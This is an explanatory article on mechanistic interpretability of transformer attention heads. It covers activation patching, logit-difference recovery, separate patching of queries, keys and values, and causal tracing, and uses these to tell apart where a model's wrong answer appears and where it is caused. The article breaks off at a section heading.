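# Distinguishing where an error appears from where it is caused in transformer attention

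## What an attention head computes and what counts as causing an error

Large language models are transformers, neural networks that turn a text into a sequence of vectors, revise those vectors layer by layer, and predict the next word from the last vector. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one word to another, and even a small model has over a hundred. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, can record which words each head reads. When a model answers wrongly, they often find a head reading the wrong word. That head may have caused the error, or it may have worked correctly on wrong information from earlier layers. The record of what it read can look the same in both cases.

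In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical failure. Early in a 44-message conversation, a user says that a visual learning style works best, and four messages later says they prefer reading. Near the end, the user adds that visual was an earlier choice and is no longer current, then asks for the learning style set in the most recent explicit update. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, answered "visual", while GPT-4o answered the same prompt correctly. Guo and colleagues did not trace the heads behind Qwen's answer. But in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that makes the same kind of mistake, they found a head that, on wrong answers, gives an average of 40% of its attention to the current value and 60% to outdated ones. As a running example, suppose that a similar head produced "visual" in the conversation above.

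### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. Each token position then has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observes that the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays available to every later layer unless a later component cancels it by adding the opposite vector.

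Each layer has two parts. The attention heads come first and work in parallel, each adding its own result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, follows. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes this network as applied "to each position separately and identically". So an MLP can transform whatever the stream already holds at the word "reading", but only a head can bring something there from another word. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model's preferred answer is the token with the highest logit.

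Current models also rescale the stream before each part reads it. *Weight Patching* (2026), which presents a method for tracing behaviour to a model's parameters, writes the attention half of layer $l$ as

$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1})).$$

The formulas below omit the rescaling, as Elhage and colleagues do, because one can fold all of it except a variable scaling factor into the neighbouring weights.

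### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as a layer receives it. In the example, $i$ is the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer, and $j$ runs over the positions it can look back at (including its own). The head multiplies these vectors by three matrices of learned weights:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

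The query $q_i$ encodes what the reading position looks for. The key $k_j$ encodes what position $j$ offers for matching, and the value $v_j$ is what the head copies if it reads there. The match between query and key is the attention score, a scaled dot product:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key. Vaswani and colleagues explain the square root with a small calculation. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. At $d_k = 64$, the size they used, a typical raw score would be about 8 in magnitude. They suspected that scores this large push the next step, the softmax, into a region where training gets almost no gradient. Dividing by 8 brings the scores back to a magnitude of about 1.

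The softmax turns scores into weights that sum to one, the attention pattern:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The sum stops at $i$ because a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Suppose there are only two positions, "reading" with a score of 2.0 and "visual" with 2.4. Their weights are about 0.40 and 0.60, so a lead of 0.4 is enough to produce the split in the running example. Because the weights always sum to 1, "reading" can also lose attention when another position's score rises and its own stays the same.

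Finally the head mixes the values according to the weights, multiplies by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + h_i.$$

The other heads in the layer add their own outputs at the same point. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens the operation to a memory searched by content, with keys as addresses and values as the contents stored there. Substituting the first formula into the last gives $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, essentially the form that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses. The pattern $A$ determines where the information comes from and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what information is moved, and a head can do either of these jobs well and the other badly.

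Only the four matrices belong to the head itself. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every prompt. The query, keys, values, scores, pattern and output all depend on $x$, and from the second layer on, $x$ includes what earlier heads and MLPs wrote. Elhage and colleagues call it composition when one head's output enters a later head's query, key or value. Composition through the query or key changes where the later head reads, and composition through the value changes what it copies.

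Because of the causal mask, the vectors at the first mention of "visual" depend only on the text up to that word. The update comes four messages later, so no layer can mark that mention as outdated. That information can reach the head only through the query at the end or through the vectors at later positions, which might, for instance, mark "reading" as the newer choice.

### Site and origin

The site of an error is a component where one can observe the wrong behaviour, such as a head attending to "visual". The origin is the earliest step that failed to do its part correctly even though the necessary information was available to it. By this definition the key at the first "visual" is not an origin, even if it produces a high attention score, because the information needed to lower that score was never available at that position.

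The site and origin of an error can be layers apart. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, 2023) studied GPT-2 Medium on questions that ask for the colour of one of three objects. Some middle-layer heads that steer later heads away from wrong candidates on another task were also active here, but they were "receiving incorrect biases" and their signal did not help. They speculate that the information about which object the question concerns is not fully formed when those heads run. If that is right, the unhelpful heads are a site and the origin is elsewhere. It could also be that no single step failed, and the model had too few layers to finish one job before starting the next.

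That last possibility shows a weakness in the notion of origin. Identifying an error's origin depends on knowing what role each step played, which researchers have to infer from experiments. Two people who assign the steps different roles may name different origins for the same wrong answer.

With that caveat, a wrong answer that passes through a head can come about in at least these ways:

- The query is wrong. Earlier layers assembled the wrong request at the final position, say "a learning style" without "the latest", and the head matched that request faithfully. Merullo and colleagues produced something close to this deliberately. When they blocked the final position from attending to the relevant words of the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, roughly what random choice among three colours would give.
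- The key is wrong. The right position lacks the mark by which the head could recognise it, or a wrong position carries that mark. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), the source position's key depends on local preparation from the token just before it. Restoring that key recovered substantially more than restoring the query, the value at the same position, or keys at other positions.
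- The value is wrong at a correctly chosen position. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) compares runs in which retrieved material supports or contradicts the right procedure, and swaps attention weights and value vectors between them separately. The values account for most of the repair.
- The head misreads adequate inputs. The information is in the stream, but the head's own matrices do not pick it up, or give it less weight than something else. Elhage and colleagues found clean cases in models with a single attention layer, where a head's inputs are little more than the tokens themselves. A head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because its weights cannot represent the three-way dependence. No earlier layer exists to take the blame.
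- A later component discards a correct result. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on models that count letters in words, names the pattern in its title. Components capable of it certainly exist: Merullo and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2 Medium that lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to.

A wrong query, a wrong key and a misreading head can all produce the same attention map, with most of the weight on "visual" and too little on "reading". If the value is wrong or a later component discards the head's output, the map looks normal but the answer is still wrong. Several of these faults can occur together.

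### Activation patching, logit difference and recovery

To identify causes, researchers intervene on the model, and their standard tool is activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its counterpart from another run and measures the change in the output. The two runs use matched prompts, one that leads to the right answer (the successful run) and one that leads to the wrong answer (the failed run). Guo and colleagues created the successful version of their synthetic prompts by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. This kept the same values at the same positions, but the earlier values no longer belonged to the variable in the question.

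The procedure has three passes, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) calls the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The experimenter runs the successful prompt and stores its activations, then runs the failed prompt and records the output. In the third pass, the experimenter runs the failed prompt again but overwrites the activation at one chosen place, such as the output of one head at the final token, with the stored one. The model then computes everything after that point from the altered residual stream.

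Copying an activation from the successful run into the failed one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If the answer depends on two parallel components both being right, restoring only one of them in a failed run changes nothing, while breaking either one in a successful run noticeably worsens the output. A patch that fails to restore the right answer therefore does not rule out the component as a cause of the error.

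The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{reading}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{visual}).$$

The logit difference is positive when the model gives "reading" the higher logit. A component that raises the logits of all learning styles equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between the two candidates. It also suits the architecture, because every component adds a vector to the residual stream, and each addition shifts the logit difference by some amount, up to the rescaling.

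Recovery expresses the effect of a replacement as a share of the gap between the two runs. Guo and colleagues and the letter-counting study both use this form:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{replaced}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{failed}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{successful}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{failed}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the successful run, −2 in the failed run, and +1.5 in the failed run with one head's output replaced. Then $R = (1.5 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.7$, a recovery of 70%. A recovery of zero means the replacement did not change the logit difference, and a negative recovery means it pushed the model further towards the wrong answer. In this example the model prefers the correct answer only once recovery passes 40%, so a patch that recovers 30% affects the computation, but the model still answers "visual".

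In the same example, a patch can score a recovery of 40% without restoring anything about "reading". If the patch merely damages the model until it has no preference between the two words, the logit difference still moves from −2 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the logits of the two answers individually.

### What a repaired head output leaves open

A head can affect the answer directly and indirectly. Its output is added to the residual stream, which feeds the logits after the last layer, and this contribution is the head's direct effect. Every later head and MLP also reads the altered stream and may change its own output in response, which produces the indirect effect. Of the 3.5 points gained in the example, perhaps 1.0 comes directly and 2.5 comes from later heads that now find the right word. Ordinary patching measures only the total effect,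 as Merullo and colleagues explain. It gives the same result whether head A acts on the answer only through a later head B, or acts on it directly while B amplifies or dampens the signal. Path patching separates the two by letting a change travel only along chosen routes.

That ambiguity concerns what happens after the head, but a more serious one for finding an error's origin concerns what happened before it. In a typical use of the method, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) takes one head's output at the last token of a number sequence whose differences repeat, and inserts it into a run on a flat sequence of 100s. The inserted vector is $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where the attention pattern $A$ and the values $v$ both come from the clean run. It depends on that run's query, keys and values, which all depend on what earlier layers wrote.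 If the insertion repairs the answer, it does so by replacing the head's behaviour and its inputs together.

In the running example, a recovery of 70% is equally consistent with several explanations. Earlier layers may have built a query that omits "latest", or failed to mark "reading" as an update. The head may also have received correct inputs and still given more weight to "visual". In each case, its output was wrong in the failed run and right in the successful one, and the experiment tests only the outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron turns the combination into the answer. Restoring only the neuron's output repairs the completion even when the head before it has the wrong input, because the stored activation comes from a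 run in which every earlier component worked properly.

The head's matrices are identical in both runs, so any difference in its output comes from its inputs, and ultimately from the prompts. A difference in behavior therefore doesn't show that the head is at fault. Saying the head itself caused the error means that its inputs in the failed run contained the necessary information, in a form its matrices could have used, and that it still read the wrong word. Replacing the head's output does not test that claim, because it removes the head's response to those inputs from the computation.

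## From attention maps to separate tests of queries, keys and values, 2019 onwards

Testing how a head responds to its inputs requires intervening inside the head, on its attention weights or on its queries, keys and values. Researchers started with the weights. By 2019, papers on language models often showed attention as a heatmap over the input words, implying that the highlighted words were responsible for the output. Two papers from that year disagreed about whether such heatmaps explain the output.

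### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the prediction depends on that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

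"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) compared how attention ranked the words in a text with two other rankings, one based on how sensitive the output was to each word (its gradient) and the other on how much the output changed when the word was deleted. It measured agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and gradients had a mean correlation of 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

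"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights change the prediction by replacing only the weights and keeping the word vectors fixed. On one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01. For the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones "was", but the output was 0.01 (strongly negative) with both. The search often succeeded on other texts too. One exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where moving attention away from a few words changed the output, probably because those words are strong evidence of the disease.

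Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replaced weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the rest of the model and chosen new ones freely for each text. For an average IMDB review of 179 tokens, they could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks barely need attention. Forcing equal weights on all words lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news classification task.

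In their view, a fair alternative set of weights has to come from a model that actually produces it. So they trained an adversary, a complete model $a$ that imitates the predictions of the ordinary model $b$ while attending to different words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The total variation distance (TVD) penalises differences between the predictions $\hat{y}$, the KL divergence rewards differences between the attention weights $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On IMDB, one such adversary reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the ordinary model, with clearly different attention. But the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the new weights were less useful when Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On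 IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with the ordinary model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. The adversary's weights also did much worse than the ordinary ones on two of the other three tasks, and equally well on the third.

How freely the attention weights can vary also seems to depend on the task and the method. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights one text at a time, and found them in question answering too. In an example that *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) adapts from them, the question is where John travelled, and shifting the attention to an irrelevant word barely changes the output. But when *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and for inference between sentences, the method failed to produce different attention.

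Jain and Wallace's intervention is still useful for tracing an error. In the running example, one could move the head's attention from "visual" to "reading" and change nothing else. If the model still answers "visual", correcting this head's attention is not enough to fix the answer. If the answer changes, the attention mattered, but the test doesn't show why the head preferred "visual". Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that other parts of the model produce the attention weights raises that question.

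### What a head reads when it attends to a position

Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused their weak correlations. Its vector for a word can depend on every other word in the text, yet a heatmap assigns the weight to that word alone. When they used a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

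In a transformer, the same problem begins at the second layer, because first-layer heads have already copied information between positions. In the running example, suppose a first-layer head at the full stop after "reading" gives 0.8 of its attention to "reading", and a later head at the end of the prompt gives 0.9 of its attention to that full stop. The later head's map highlights the full stop, but "reading" has an effective weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 through this route. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and what it copies depends on the value and output matrices of both.

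The weights can also misrepresent how much a head copies. When nothing in the text matches, a head may attend to a default token whose value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore display each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 then becomes 0.06, while a weight of 0.4 on one of length 2 becomes 0.8.

A head with highly concentrated attention may also matter very little. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Its regression version has three heads per layer for exchanging information between groups of columns. The researchers measured how concentrated each head's attention was with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the weight is on one item and 1 when the weight is spread evenly. On a task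 with the rule $y = ab + c$, two heads in the first layer both had an entropy of 0.22. Removing one of them changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head on that task, while removing the other had almost no effect. The same contrast appeared on a second task with 50 input columns. Both datasets are synthetic, and a small effect on removal can also mean that other components compensated. But the result still shows that one cannot infer a head's importance from how concentrated its attention is.

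### The QK and OV matrices

To find out why a head attends to a position, one has to examine the score behind the weight. Substituting the formulas for the query and the key gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Elhage and colleagues call this the QK matrix and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ the OV matrix. They show that the two have separate functions with a thought experiment in which a model runs once, storing all its attention patterns, and then runs again with those patterns forced. The queries and keys have no effect in the second run. If the model has only attention layers, its logits become a linear function of the tokens, apart from the rescaling.

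In the first layer, $x_i$ and $x_j$ hold only the original tokens. In a second attention layer, each is a token vector $t$ plus the output $h$ of the first layer's heads. Multiplying out the score (without the scaling) gives four terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = t_i^\top W_{QK} t_j + h_i^\top W_{QK} t_j + t_i^\top W_{QK} h_j + h_i^\top W_{QK} h_j.$$

The term with both $t_i$ and $t_j$ compares the two original tokens. Query composition appears in the terms with $h_i$, and key composition in the terms with $h_j$. Value composition does not affect the score, so it has no term. Later QK attribution methods extend this expansion to individual features.

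The standard example of key composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text reaches a second "D". An induction head at that position attends to the first "urs" and raises its probability as the next token. The original tokens alone would not produce this match. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has copied information about the first "D" to the position of "urs", so the induction head's key there encodes the preceding token and matches its query, which encodes the current token. Elhage and colleagues found that these heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words usually follow each other don't help.

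Suppose the previous-token head fails to copy "D". The induction head then finds no match at "urs" and attends to another position. Its attention map looks wrong, but its own matrices are intact and the error began a layer earlier.

### Why the wrong token gets more attention

The softmax divides every position's exponentiated score by the same sum. When one compares two positions, that sum cancels:

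$$\frac{A_{\text{wrong}}}{A_{\text{right}}} = e^{\,s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot (k_{\text{wrong}} - k_{\text{right}})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The wrong token gets more attention than the right one exactly when $q \cdot (k_{\text{wrong}} - k_{\text{right}})$ is positive. Adding the same vector to both keys doesn't change the ratio of the two attention weights, and neither does changing the query in a direction perpendicular to the difference between the keys. A query can therefore differ greatly between two runs without contributing to the error. Other positions may take attention away from both tokens, but they don't affect which of the two gets more.

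Let $q$ and $k$ be the vectors in a successful run, and $q + \Delta q$ and $k + \Delta k$ those in a failed run. The change in their dot product is

$$(q + \Delta q)\cdot(k + \Delta k) - q \cdot k = \underbrace{\Delta q \cdot k}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{q \cdot \Delta k}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{\Delta q \cdot \Delta k}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The same expansion holds if $k$ stands for the difference between the two keys. If only the query changed, only the query term is nonzero. If both the query and $k$ changed, the interaction term makes the result of a patch depend on its direction. Copying the query from the failed run into the successful run adds only the query term, while copying the query from the successful run into the failed run removes both the query term and the interaction term.

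### A two-dimensional example

Take a head with two-dimensional vectors and identity matrices for its weights, so that each query or key equals the residual stream it comes from. Let the first coordinate stand for "latest" and the second for "outdated". In the successful run,

$$q = (2,0), \qquad k_{\text{right}} = (2,0), \qquad k_{\text{wrong}} = (0,2).$$

The right token scores $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ and the wrong token scores 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.94 and 0.06.

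Suppose earlier layers produce the wrong query, $q = (0,2)$, but leave the keys unchanged. The two tokens' scores swap, and the wrong token gets 0.94 of the attention. Restoring the query repairs the pattern, while restoring the keys has no effect because they never changed. Now suppose the query is correct but earlier layers give the outdated token a strong "latest" mark, $k_{\text{wrong}} = (3,0)$. The wrong token then scores $6/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$ and gets 0.80 of the attention. Restoring that key repairs the pattern, and restoring the query has no effect.

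The two faults can also occur together. With $q = (0,2)$ and $k_{\text{wrong}} = (3,0)$, both tokens score 0 and each get a weight of 0.50. Before the division by $\sqrt{2}$, the wrong token's lead was −4 in the successful run. The query term adds 8 to this lead, the key term adds 6, and the interaction term subtracts 10, leaving a lead of 0. Although both vectors are faulty, restoring only one makes the pattern worse. The wrong token's weight rises to 0.80 if only the query is restored and to 0.94 if only the key is restored.

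| Fault | Weight on the wrong token | After restoring the query input | After restoring the wrong token's key input | After restoring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Key | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Query and key | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Head's key matrix | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the earlier layers deliver the correct inputs, but the head's own key matrix exchanges the two coordinates:

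$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right token's input $(2,0)$ becomes the key $(0,2)$, and the wrong token's input $(0,2)$ becomes the key $(2,0)$. The head gives the wrong token an attention weight of 0.94, as it did with the query fault. Replacing the head's inputs with correct ones changes nothing because they are already correct. Feeding it the faulty request $(0,2)$ would make it attend mostly to the right token, because the two errors cancel.

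Patching between two runs of one model can never produce the result in this last row. Both runs use the same matrices, so restoring the query and all the keys from a successful run always restores that run's attention pattern. A head that misreads adequate inputs will therefore look like a query fault or a key fault. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the inputs should have contained.

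### Separate tests in a vision-language model

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which this knowledge is available. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They showed it a strip of four panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model turns the image into 576 tokens that come before the question. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model produces its letter at the colon.

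Each experiment copies activations from a source run into a target run. The two images contain the same four shapes in different orders, the questions name different shapes, and all eight letters differ. Suppose the target image shows, from left to right, a star with A, a heart with B, a circle with C and a square with E, and the question asks about the star. The source image shows a circle with F, a square with G, a heart with H and a star with K, and the question asks about the heart. The target run can now end in five different answers, depending on what the patch transferred:

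| What the patch transferred | What the target run does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Reads its own star | A |
| The source's finished answer | Copies the source's letter | H |
| The source's request, "heart" | Reads the heart in its own image | B |
| The source's layout | Reads panel 4, where the source image has its star | E |
| The source's resolved pointer, "panel 3" | Reads panel 3 of its own image | C |

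A resolved pointer specifies which panel to read, but not which letter the panel contains. An ordinary recovery score measures how far a patch moves the output towards one expected answer. In this design, the answer shows which kind of information the patch transferred.

To choose heads, Gandikota and colleagues patched each of the model's 1,152 heads separately on 200 pairs of runs and ranked them by effect. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many heads to patch together, and 500 more to test the chosen sets. The key experiments intervened at the shape token, the word "star" in the question. Replacing the queries of the top eight heads moved the request, the equivalent of B, in 81.0% of cases. Letting eight heads read the source's image keys moved the layout, the equivalent of E, in 83.1% of cases. Doing both moved the resolved pointer, the equivalent of C, in 95.0% of cases. With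 $s$ for the source and $t$ for the target, the three experiments change the match from $q_t \cdot k_t$ to $q_s \cdot k_t$, $q_t \cdot k_s$ and $q_s \cdot k_s$ respectively, and each product selects a different panel.

Patching the complete outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 also moved the pointer, in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Gandikota and colleagues call the 16 heads binding heads because they match the shape in the question to a place in the image. The output patch alone would not have shown that the queries supply the request and the keys supply the layout. The image values contribute little to the choice of panel, since the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases when the binding heads read the source's values.

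The query result is less clear-cut than the key result. In 8.1% of cases, the query patch sent the model to the source's panel, so some of these queries already carried part of the pointer. This is plausible because the heads span several layers, and later heads can use the output of earlier ones. The researchers also traced the request back to the first layer's MLP. Patching its output at the shape token moved the request in 98.3% of cases, while patching any other MLP did so in at most 6.1%.

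These experiments show that the binding heads can set the pointer, but the model does not depend on them alone. When the researchers blocked the 16 heads and two related ones from attending to the image at the shape token, the model still answered correctly in 84.9% of cases. Blocking every head at that token reduced accuracy to 40.4%.

### Patching a key that several heads share

The model's architecture complicates the test of keys. Each layer has 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Overwriting a stored key would change the attention scores of all four heads, so the experimenter could not attribute the result to one of them.

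Gandikota and colleagues avoid this by leaving the stored keys alone. For the chosen head, they recompute only the scores for the image tokens, using the target's query and the source's keys:

$$s_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_i^{\text{target}} \cdot k_j^{\text{source}}}{\sqrt{d_k}} \quad \text{for each image token } j.$$

The head's values and its scores for text tokens stay the same, and the other three heads still use the original keys. The softmax then runs over the edited scores as usual.

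The value test holds the attention weights fixed instead. If $o$ is the head's output before the output matrix, and $S$ is the set of positions whose values the experimenter replaces, the new output is

$$o^{\text{new}} = o + \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}\,(v_j^{\text{new}} - v_j).$$

The query test copies the query after the model has encoded its position. The source and target prompts align token by token, so the copied query has the same positional encoding as the one it replaces.

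### Heads that execute a pointer resolved earlier

The binding heads work at the shape token, but the model answers eight tokens later, at the colon. Sixteen relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the pointer between the two positions. Replacing the values they read moved the pointer in 87.5% of cases. Replacing their queries left the answer unchanged in 86.9% of cases, and replacing the keys of the text they read did so in 99.2%. So the relay heads get the pointer from the values they read, whereas the binding heads produce it by matching queries with keys.

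At the colon, 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 then use the pointer to read a panel. Their queries determine which panel they read. Replacing these queries with the source's made the model read the source's panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads. The values supply the letter. When the heads kept their own queries and attention weights but read the source's image values, the model gave the letter that the source image had in the target's panel in 93.7% of cases.

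In one experiment, researchers introduced a fault themselves to separate where an error appears from where it is caused. They patched the binding heads at the shape token, which normally makes the gaze heads attend to the wrong panel. When they then held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, a simple method related to path patching, the model gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases. Letting the relay heads read their original values also restored the answer, in 99.8% of cases. Both repairs were made downstream of the fault. An attention map of the gaze heads would have shown them attending to the wrong panel, although the error came from the pointer they received.

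A change to the keys can produce a similar delayed error when the model lists several answers. The target image has matching shapes in panels 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the model has already written the letters from panels 1 and 3. The source image is identical except that the letters in panels 3 and 4 are swapped. Gandikota and colleagues gave the binding heads at the last written letter the source's keys. In 84.2% of cases, the model then went straight to panel 6, as if it had already listed panel 4. The omission appears one answer after the altered match.

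Patching gaze heads worked more often when the heads were chosen by experiment than when they were chosen by their attention maps. An earlier study by Gandikota and Bau had selected gaze heads by where they attended while the model described comic panels. Patching the queries of the top 100 heads from that list moved the pointer in 64.2% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the 32 heads chosen by patching. The gap was larger for the image values, at 50.0% against 93.7%. Part of the difference may come from the task, since describing a comic requires more than reading letters.

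When all 32 heads chosen by patching were blocked from the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases. The letter appears only in the image, but text tokens between the shape and the colon had already picked it up, and the colon could get it from them. Blocking those tokens as well reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

Without any intervention, the model answered 98.0% of questions correctly in a preliminary check with all 26 letters. Of the errors, 61.0% were letters that appeared nowhere in the image, such as O in place of Q. In 97.6% of these, the earlier study's gaze heads were on the correct panel, so the model had attended to the right place but misread the letter. About two-fifths of the errors (0.8% of all answers) were letters from another panel. Gandikota and colleagues then removed five easily confused letters and kept only pairs in which the model answered both questions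 correctly, so the patching experiments show how the mechanism works when the model succeeds.

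## Path patching: finding which earlier components shaped a head's query, key or value

If restoring a head's query repairs its attention, the next task is to find the component that wrote the faulty query. There are many candidates. Because the residual stream is a sum, the query is one too (apart from the rescaling):

$$q_i = W_Q t_i + \sum_{c} W_Q\, c_i.$$

Here $t_i$ is the original token vector, and $c_i$ runs over the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs at position $i$. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 108 heads and nine MLPs contribute to the query of a head in the tenth layer. Path patching tests such contributions one at a time. It builds on two methods that measure how much a component matters but do not identify which later components its output affects.

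### Causal mediation and causal tracing

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to attention heads. It gives a medical example in which a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis divides the drug's total effect into an indirect effect, which passes through the aspirin, and a direct effect, which is the rest. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and an attention head corresponds to the aspirin. "Direct" and "indirect" here describe the effect of the changed word, not the head's own effect on the logits.

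Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", it gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%. To study attention, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he", recorded one head's attention weights, and then ran the original sentence with those weights. The resulting change in the odds of the two continuations is the indirect effect through that head. In GPT-2 small, ten heads together produced as large an effect as all 144.

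Like ordinary activation patching, this measurement does not distinguish a head that influences the answer itself from one that changes a later head's query.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a related method, causal tracing, to find where a model recalls facts. The researchers ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored the activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring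 MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether a restored state has its effect through the MLPs. They restored a state at the subject while holding the MLPs at that token at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so their influence must pass through later MLPs. The test cannot show that one head's output reaches another head's query, which is the kind of route that matters when a head reads the wrong word.

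### The four passes

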